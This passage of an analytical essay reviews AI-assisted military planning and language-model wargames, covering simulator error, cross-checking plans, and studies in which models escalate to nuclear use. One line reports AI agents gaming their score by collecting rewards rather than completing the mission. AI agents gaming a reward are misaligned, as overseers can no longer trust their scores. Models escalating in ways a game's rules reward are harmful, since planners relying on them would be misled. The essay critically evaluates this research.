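Gallitelli (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*, argues that staffs could come to trust such numbers too much. Gallitelli, an Italian Army major writing in a Marine Corps University journal, uses COA-GPT as a case study and warns about overfitting, opaque reasoning and the neglect of human factors. Drawing on the military theorist Carl von Clausewitz, Gallitelli argues that counting forces leaves out courage and the enemy's reactions, that each side's actions change what the other does, and that much of the information in war is wrong.

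Gallitelli's main historical example is the American body count in Vietnam. Under Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara, the military measured progress by enemy deaths. Units exaggerated their figures to please superiors, and the count didn't measure how determined the enemy was to keep fighting. In a later study of the war, only 2% of American commanders considered the body count an effective measure. AGAMOTTO's agents likewise raised their score without destroying the enemy squad, though they did it by collecting available rewards and not by falsifying reports.

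Gallitelli's article cites a study of 752 battles between 1904 and 1991 that found force ratios and casualty estimates useful, and it recommends software as an aid to human judgement. Many of its objections apply equally to a staff that works out force ratios by hand. Software makes the problem worse when it searches for the plan with the best score, because leaving a factor out of the calculation then affects which plans reach the commander. COA-GPT does no such search, and the greater risk there is that a fluent explanation persuades the reader.

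Other RAND researchers recommend a gradual approach. Bunch, Hou and colleagues (2024), in *Risk Assessment of Reinforcement Learning AI Systems*, advise the Pentagon to learn the limits of reinforcement learning and consider narrow problems first. Walsh, Menthe and colleagues (2021), in *Exploring the Feasibility and Utility of Machine Learning-Assisted Command and Control*, recommend choosing measures of performance, effectiveness and suitability for each planning task, then assessing the software against them, which would at least keep evaluators from mistaking a fast program for an effective one.

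### Checking a plan in a second simulator

A staff can also run the chosen plan in a simulator that wasn't used to produce it. In *Using AI in Wargaming Simulation as a Multi-Domain Decision Support Tool*, Chance, Pender and colleagues came close to doing this at the British consultancy Frazer-Nash. Their software plays Red, the enemy, and looks for plans that would defeat Blue, the user's own force. They trained agents in two simulators, the fairly simple RET and the detailed commercial wargame Command: Modern Operations.

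In RET, the trained agent won 91% of 200 test campaigns, while a plan written by a human user won 27%. In the commercial wargame, the best agent won about 85% of 500. The results show that the method works in two simulators, but each simulator had its own scenario and no plan ran in both, so they don't show whether a plan from one would succeed in the other.

Chance and colleagues recommend using a richer simulator alongside the RET version, since RET leaves out morale, fatigue and fuel. Training ran more than eight times as fast in RET, so it makes sense to search there and check the result in the slower simulator. For example, the Red agent's tactic of waiting at the limit of Blue's weapon range before attacking needs such a check, because whether it would work in reality depends on how sharply that range ends.

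As with Van Riper's attack, a simulator error does less harm when the plan is the enemy's, because Blue only wastes some effort preparing for a plan that would not work. The software could still miss a dangerous Red plan that scores too low in the simulator.

A second simulator helps most when its errors are independent of the first one's. Suppose the winning plan has a true value of $v$ and the first simulator overrates it by $e$, so it scores $v+e$. If the errors in both simulators are normally distributed with a mean of zero and the same spread, and their correlation is $\rho$, the expected score in the second simulator is

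$$v + \rho e$$

In the earlier example of a search over 100 plans with ordinary errors, the highest score was about 35, with about 18 points from the plan's true value and about 18 from error.

| Correlation between errors | Score in the first simulator | Expected score in the second | True value |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 35 | 18 | 18 |
| 0.5 | 35 | 27 | 18 |
| 0.9 | 35 | 34 | 18 |
| 1 | 35 | 35 | 18 |

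If the two simulators' errors are independent, the second score is right on average, because nobody chose the plan for that score. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, the second score is lower than the first by only half the amount the first was overstated. At 0.9 the score hardly falls, and the staff may take the agreement as proof that the first score was right.

Two military simulators can easily share errors. They may use the same weapon data, maps or assumptions about how an enemy fights. A more detailed simulator isn't necessarily more independent, since it can add fuel and weather but keep the same scripted enemy. Nobody can calculate how correlated the errors are just by comparing the simulators, because the calculation requires the plans' true values.

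If a staff runs all 100 plans in the second simulator and picks the new winner, it is selecting for that simulator's errors, and the winning score is again too high. Adding the second simulator to the search may still produce a better plan, but the staff would then need a third simulator for an independent estimate of how well the plan performs.

A plan that fails the check isn't necessarily bad, because the second simulator may be wrong. If the staff rejects every plan on which the two disagree, it will lose some new plans that would have worked. It can learn more by finding the assumption that causes the disagreement and testing it directly. If one simulator lets tanks cross the wet field at full speed and the other doesn't, a crew can drive a tank across a similar field. If both simulators leave out mud, they will agree, and comparing them won't reveal the error.

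## Wargames that no field test can check

An army can check how its simulator models mud by driving a tank across a wet field, but it can't start a war or a nuclear crisis to test a plan. The plan's success would depend largely on what leaders decide under pressure, and there are few real cases to learn from. Armed forces study these decisions with wargames.

*Too Much Tech Can Ruin Wargames* (Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar, 2025) describes a typical game at the U.S. Naval War College, where all three authors work. Two opposing teams write orders for their forces. A group of experts decides the outcome using the best available data, professional judgement and sometimes dice. The players see what happened and write new orders.

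Some wargames are for teaching. Others, called analytic wargames, are meant to answer a question, such as how a crisis over Taiwan might develop. *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate* (Panda and Reddie, 2026) divides analytic wargames into those that explore a new problem and those designed to be repeated many times so that planners can draw inferences from the results.

### Insight or experiment

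Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar argue that wargames produce insight but can't predict how a war would go. They see the value in what people do when something unexpected happens, such as losing an aircraft carrier.

An insight of this kind can be useful even if the game is unrealistic in other ways. If one team blocks a strait that the planners had assumed would stay open, the planners learn that this could happen and can investigate it by other means, but they still don't know how likely it is. If the strait closed in three games out of four, the true rate could be anywhere between about 19% and 99%, even if the game were a perfect copy of reality.

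A 2026 article in the online magazine War on the Rocks argues the opposite and proposes running analytic wargames as experiments, with a stated hypothesis, controlled variables and enough repetitions to measure the effects of chance. Most of the self-described analytic games its authors had reviewed did not meet this standard. Human players are expensive and hard to control, but language models can play hundreds of games in a few hours.

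With 400 games instead of four, the range for the strait would shrink to roughly 71% to 79%, but that would still be the rate only for those players under those rules. The article compares this to weighing a steak a hundred times with the butcher's thumb on the scale, which gives a precise but wrong answer. Every copy of a language model has the same biases, so finding them requires a comparison with something outside the model.

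### Language models as heads of state

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, had language models run eight fictional countries, with one model playing all eight in each simulation. On each of 14 simulated days, every country could send messages and take up to three other actions, from a list of 27 options ranging from trade talks to a full nuclear attack. Another language model then described the consequences.

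The researchers tested five models in three starting situations, with ten runs of each combination. One situation began after an invasion, another after a cyberattack, and a "neutral" one had no opening incident. All the models escalated at first, and none significantly de-escalated over the 14 days. The results for the neutral situation were:

| Model | Violent non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Nuclear actions per run |
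|---|---:|---:|---:|
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.0% | 0.21% | 1.2 |
| Llama 2 Chat | 2.6% | 0.20% | 0.4 |
| GPT-4 Base | 5.7% | 7.1% | 20.4 |

GPT-4 Base had not had the usual training to follow instructions and avoid harm. The countries GPT-3.5 controlled took nearly 600 actions in each simulated fortnight, and 0.21% of them were nuclear, an average of more than one nuclear action per run.

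The neutral situation still contained conflict, because the prompts gave the countries incompatible goals. One country wanted to regain its historic borders "by all available means, including military interventions". When the researchers removed the goals, GPT-3.5 took significantly fewer violent and nuclear actions, though no model's average escalation score changed significantly. With only ten runs per condition, they could easily have missed a moderate effect. Rivera and colleagues describe their work as a proof of concept and warn against using such games to predict real events.

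In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) used newer models and a more elaborate game. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 games as the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. Each turn, both players assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intention and chose one of 30 actions, ranging from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on the enemy's capital and cities. The action didn't have to match the announcement.

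Payne reports tactical nuclear use in 95% of the games and threats of strategic nuclear attack in 76%. All-out nuclear war occurred three times, but in two of those GPT-5.2 had chosen a less extreme action and a random "accident" rule raised it to the maximum. No model chose any of the eight concessions on the list.

The 95% is a share of games and GPT-3.5's 0.21% is a share of actions, so the two can't be compared. The 95% may also overstate how often the models used nuclear weapons. Payne gives each option a number and counts 450 or above as tactical use, but two of the options above 450 are threats. If he counted by number alone, the 95% would include games in which a model threatened cities but never fired a nuclear weapon.

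### What the game rewarded

After each turn in Payne's game, territory shifted towards the side that had chosen the more escalatory action, in proportion to the gap between the two actions' scores. If one side makes a limited nuclear strike (450) and the other fights an all-out conventional war (100), the gap is 350. Had the second side proposed a ceasefire (−15) instead, the gap would have been 465 and that side would have lost about a third more territory, other things being equal. The models saw descriptions of the options without the scores, but they also saw the territorial balance and both sides' past moves. Their refusal to concede was at least consistent with the way the rules rewarded escalation.

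Another rule reduced the effect of strategic nuclear threats unless one side had already used a nuclear weapon. This gave a player who wanted to make effective threats a reason to use a small nuclear weapon first. Some of the scenarios also encouraged nuclear use. In one, both leaders were told that hesitation meant certain destruction and that success "requires decisive nuclear action".

Deadlines mattered too. The win–loss records below leave out games that a model played against itself.

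| Model | Games in which it reached 450 or above | Record without a deadline | Record with a deadline |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 86% | 6–0 | 2–4 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 79% | 1–3 | 3–5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 64% | 0–4 | 6–2 |

GPT-5.2 was restrained in games without a deadline and far more aggressive in games with one. Payne acknowledges that the deadlines came with different scenarios, so the comparison can't fully separate the effect of the deadline from that of the scenario. But a deadline did change the incentives, because the game ended on that turn and the side with more territory won. Nobody could answer a nuclear strike made on the last turn, and two games ended with one.

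The rules don't explain everything, since models behaved differently under the same rules. In a scenario about keeping allies, Claude and Gemini reached a strategic nuclear threat in a 16-turn game, while GPT-5.2 played 40 turns against itself without using a nuclear weapon. Payne suspects that GPT-5.2 learned restraint in training. Panda and Reddie suggest that models in general escalate because they learn from published writing on strategy, which covers threats and resolve much more than backing down.

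The War on the Rocks article reports a small experiment suggesting that the models' behavior depended on how the game was set up. Language models played two nuclear-armed countries, Red and Blue, with an old border dispute. At first the models set their own aims, and they avoided war but carried out nuclear demonstrations. Red then received new tactical nuclear weapons, and the models avoided war again, this time without demonstrations. Finally, Red was given an explicit objective, to settle the dispute on its own terms, and the models used nuclear weapons.

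The paper proposes that escalation comes from a game's objectives, not from the models' dispositions. But it reports only a few runs of each version and acknowledges that these can't decide between the explanations. Suppose three runs without the objective all stayed peaceful and three with it all turned nuclear. If the objective made no difference and three of the six runs were going to turn nuclear anyway, chance would still put all three in the same group one time in ten.

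Besides having different goals from Payne's, their game let players describe their moves in their own words instead of choosing from a menu. A better test would run several models many times in each of four conditions, with or without an objective and with a menu or free choice. Both explanations could be right, since a model may have learned from strategic writing that a leader under orders to win should escalate.

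### A strategy fitted to the game

If a military staff used planning software to search for the strategy that most often beats these models in Payne's game, the search would probably favour one that uses a small nuclear weapon early so that later threats count in full, saves the largest strike for the last turn before a deadline, and never concedes anything. Each part of this strategy depends on a rule that the real world doesn't have. For example, the other side can still retaliate after a real deadline passes.

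The search could also fit the strategy to one opponent's habits. In games without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost every match against another model, so pressing it hard would work well there. The same strategy could be disastrous once the prompt mentioned a deadline, and just as disastrous if a newer model replaced GPT-5.2.

Planners can make this kind of mistake without running a search. Payne found that opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level actions, but opponents in this game lost territory if they backed down and had no population to protect. A reader who concluded from the 25% figure that nuclear threats rarely work would be overlooking those rules.

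### Detailed simulation at the Naval War College

One response to unrealistic games is to make the simulation more detailed. Compton, Sampson and Mroszczyk, writing for the Center for International Maritime Security, describe how the Naval War College did this in Global 21, the largest wargame in its history. More than 700 people took part over nine 20-hour days. For the first time in a major game, the college used Virtual Wizard, a set of simulation tools that helped adjudicators work out which ships each side could find and track.

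The tools needed exact positions, courses, speeds and timings, but the college's games usually leave out these details so that commanders can focus on larger decisions. The organisers therefore had a few players act as "Battle Watch" officers, who made tactical decisions minute by minute while the simulation ran. Analysts had to separate those decisions from the ones the commanders had made. Detailed models also take time to run, and the organisers warn that designers may start to build the game around what the models can process.

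Analysts also used Global 21 to test AI tools for analysis. They loaded game data into a system called MAGE and kept its findings separate from their own so they could compare the two. They concluded that such tools are improving but can't yet handle the complexity of wargame data. The tools had trouble combining information from different sources and recognising which player decisions mattered.

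Compton and Mroszczyk, who co-wrote the Global 21 paper, had already warned about too much technology in wargames in a 2025 article with Tattar. Players can question a human adjudicator who rules that a carrier has sunk, but they tend to accept the same ruling from a computer. A program that simulates thousands of enemy ships and aircraft needs assumptions about how each one behaves, and errors in those assumptions compound over several days of combat. Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar feared that commanders would learn to beat the program and then change real war plans to suit "a contrived model of adversary behavior".

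They did support using models to work out which sensors can detect what, since that depends mostly on physics. Virtual Wizard did something close to this in Global 21. But modeling sensors more accurately doesn't show whether the players on the enemy side decide as a real enemy would.

*Wargaming Lessons from Exercise Sea Dragon* (Lambert and Quinn, 2020) describes a team in a Marine Corps University tournament that stopped blaming the simulation for its losses and decided to treat the results as reality. This made the team quicker to adapt, which is good for a training exercise. But its attack helicopters fell below half strength in every match, and a planner can't tell from that how real helicopters would fare. Lambert and Quinn think realistic commercial simulations strip away individual biases, though the software still contains its designers' assumptions.

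### Wargames that helped in a real war

Compton, Mroszczyk and Tattar cite the Naval War College's games of the 1920s and 1930s as a success, although the players used little more than model ships on a floor. Admiral Chester Nimitz, who commanded the American fleet in the Pacific, later told the college that nothing in the war with Japan had been a surprise except the kamikaze attacks.

Nimitz gave this testimony after a victory, as a grateful former student. He also said that officers had played the war in many different ways, so some game was likely to resemble almost anything that happened. The one exception he named was an enemy tactic the players hadn't imagined. Judging how well the games predicted the war would also require counting the predicted events that never happened.

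The Western Approaches Tactical Unit, which the Royal Navy set up in Liverpool in early 1942, had the narrower task of working out how escort ships should protect Atlantic convoys from German submarines. Its head, Gilbert Roberts, and a staff of mostly young women from the Women's Royal Naval Service replayed convoy battles on a floor marked out as the sea. They concluded that submarines were slipping inside the convoys at night and firing at close range, while the escorts searched farther out. Their first new tactic, Raspberry, was a coordinated search close to the convoy. The unit went on to train about 5,000 officers.

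The games probably changed how escorts fought, but it is much harder to say how many ships the games saved. Convoy losses fell sharply in 1943, but by then the Allies also had more escorts, better radar, long-range aircraft, small aircraft carriers and decoded German signals. The fall in losses therefore doesn't show how much the training helped. Comparing similar groups of escorts with and without the training would give stronger evidence.

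The unit's convoy games were useful partly because escorts could try its tactics at sea within weeks and report back to the staff on what had gone wrong. Planners for a nuclear crisis lack this advantage.

### Partial tests

When no field test is possible, analysts can replay a past conflict and check whether the game produces a similar outcome. But a language model may recognise the conflict and recall how it ended, even if the countries have invented names. Analysts who keep adjusting the game until it reproduces past conflicts may also overfit it to them, so they have to hold some conflicts back for testing.

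Analysts can still use history to rule out some results. Suppose ten past crises resembled a scenario and none led to nuclear use. If the chance of nuclear use in each had been 95%, that record would be practically impossible. But it would be compatible with any chance up to about 26%, a range too wide for planning. Payne's scenarios may also be more extreme than any real crisis, and Payne points out that the world may have been lucky since 1945.

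Comparing language models with human players is another partial test. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) ran a wargame about a crisis near Taiwan with 214 national security experts in 48 teams, and had three OpenAI models simulate similar teams. Each game had two moves and 21 possible actions. The researchers found no significant difference between how often GPT-3.5 and the humans chose each of 16 actions. The number was ten for GPT-4 and nine for GPT-4o.

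By that count, GPT-3.5 behaved most like the human players, but it was more likely than the other two models to fire on Chinese vessels. The count can hide the most important difference because it treats every action as equally important. Telling the teams their priorities, which included avoiding escalation, made GPT-3.5 fire more often. The simulated players also rarely disagreed with each other, and describing them as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

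Even a close match with the experts would leave doubts. A team's first move didn't affect the second, so the game couldn't show a crisis escalating out of control. The experts were also standing in for real leaders and knew nobody would die if they made a mistake.

Analysts can also vary the game's assumptions. Rivera and colleagues tried seven changes to their prompts, including telling the models that the game was only a simulation. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) covers proliferation and arms control as well as escalation. To test a strategy, it makes sense to change whatever it seems to rely on, as with Van Riper's attack in Millennium Challenge. For a last-turn nuclear strike, the organisers could announce a deadline at turn 12 but continue the game until turn 17. If the strike wins only when the game stops at turn 12, its success depends on the deadline.

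They could also remove the menu, change the objectives or use a different model. But every version would still use a language model in place of a human leader, and Payne suggests that such models may lack the fear that restrained Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962.
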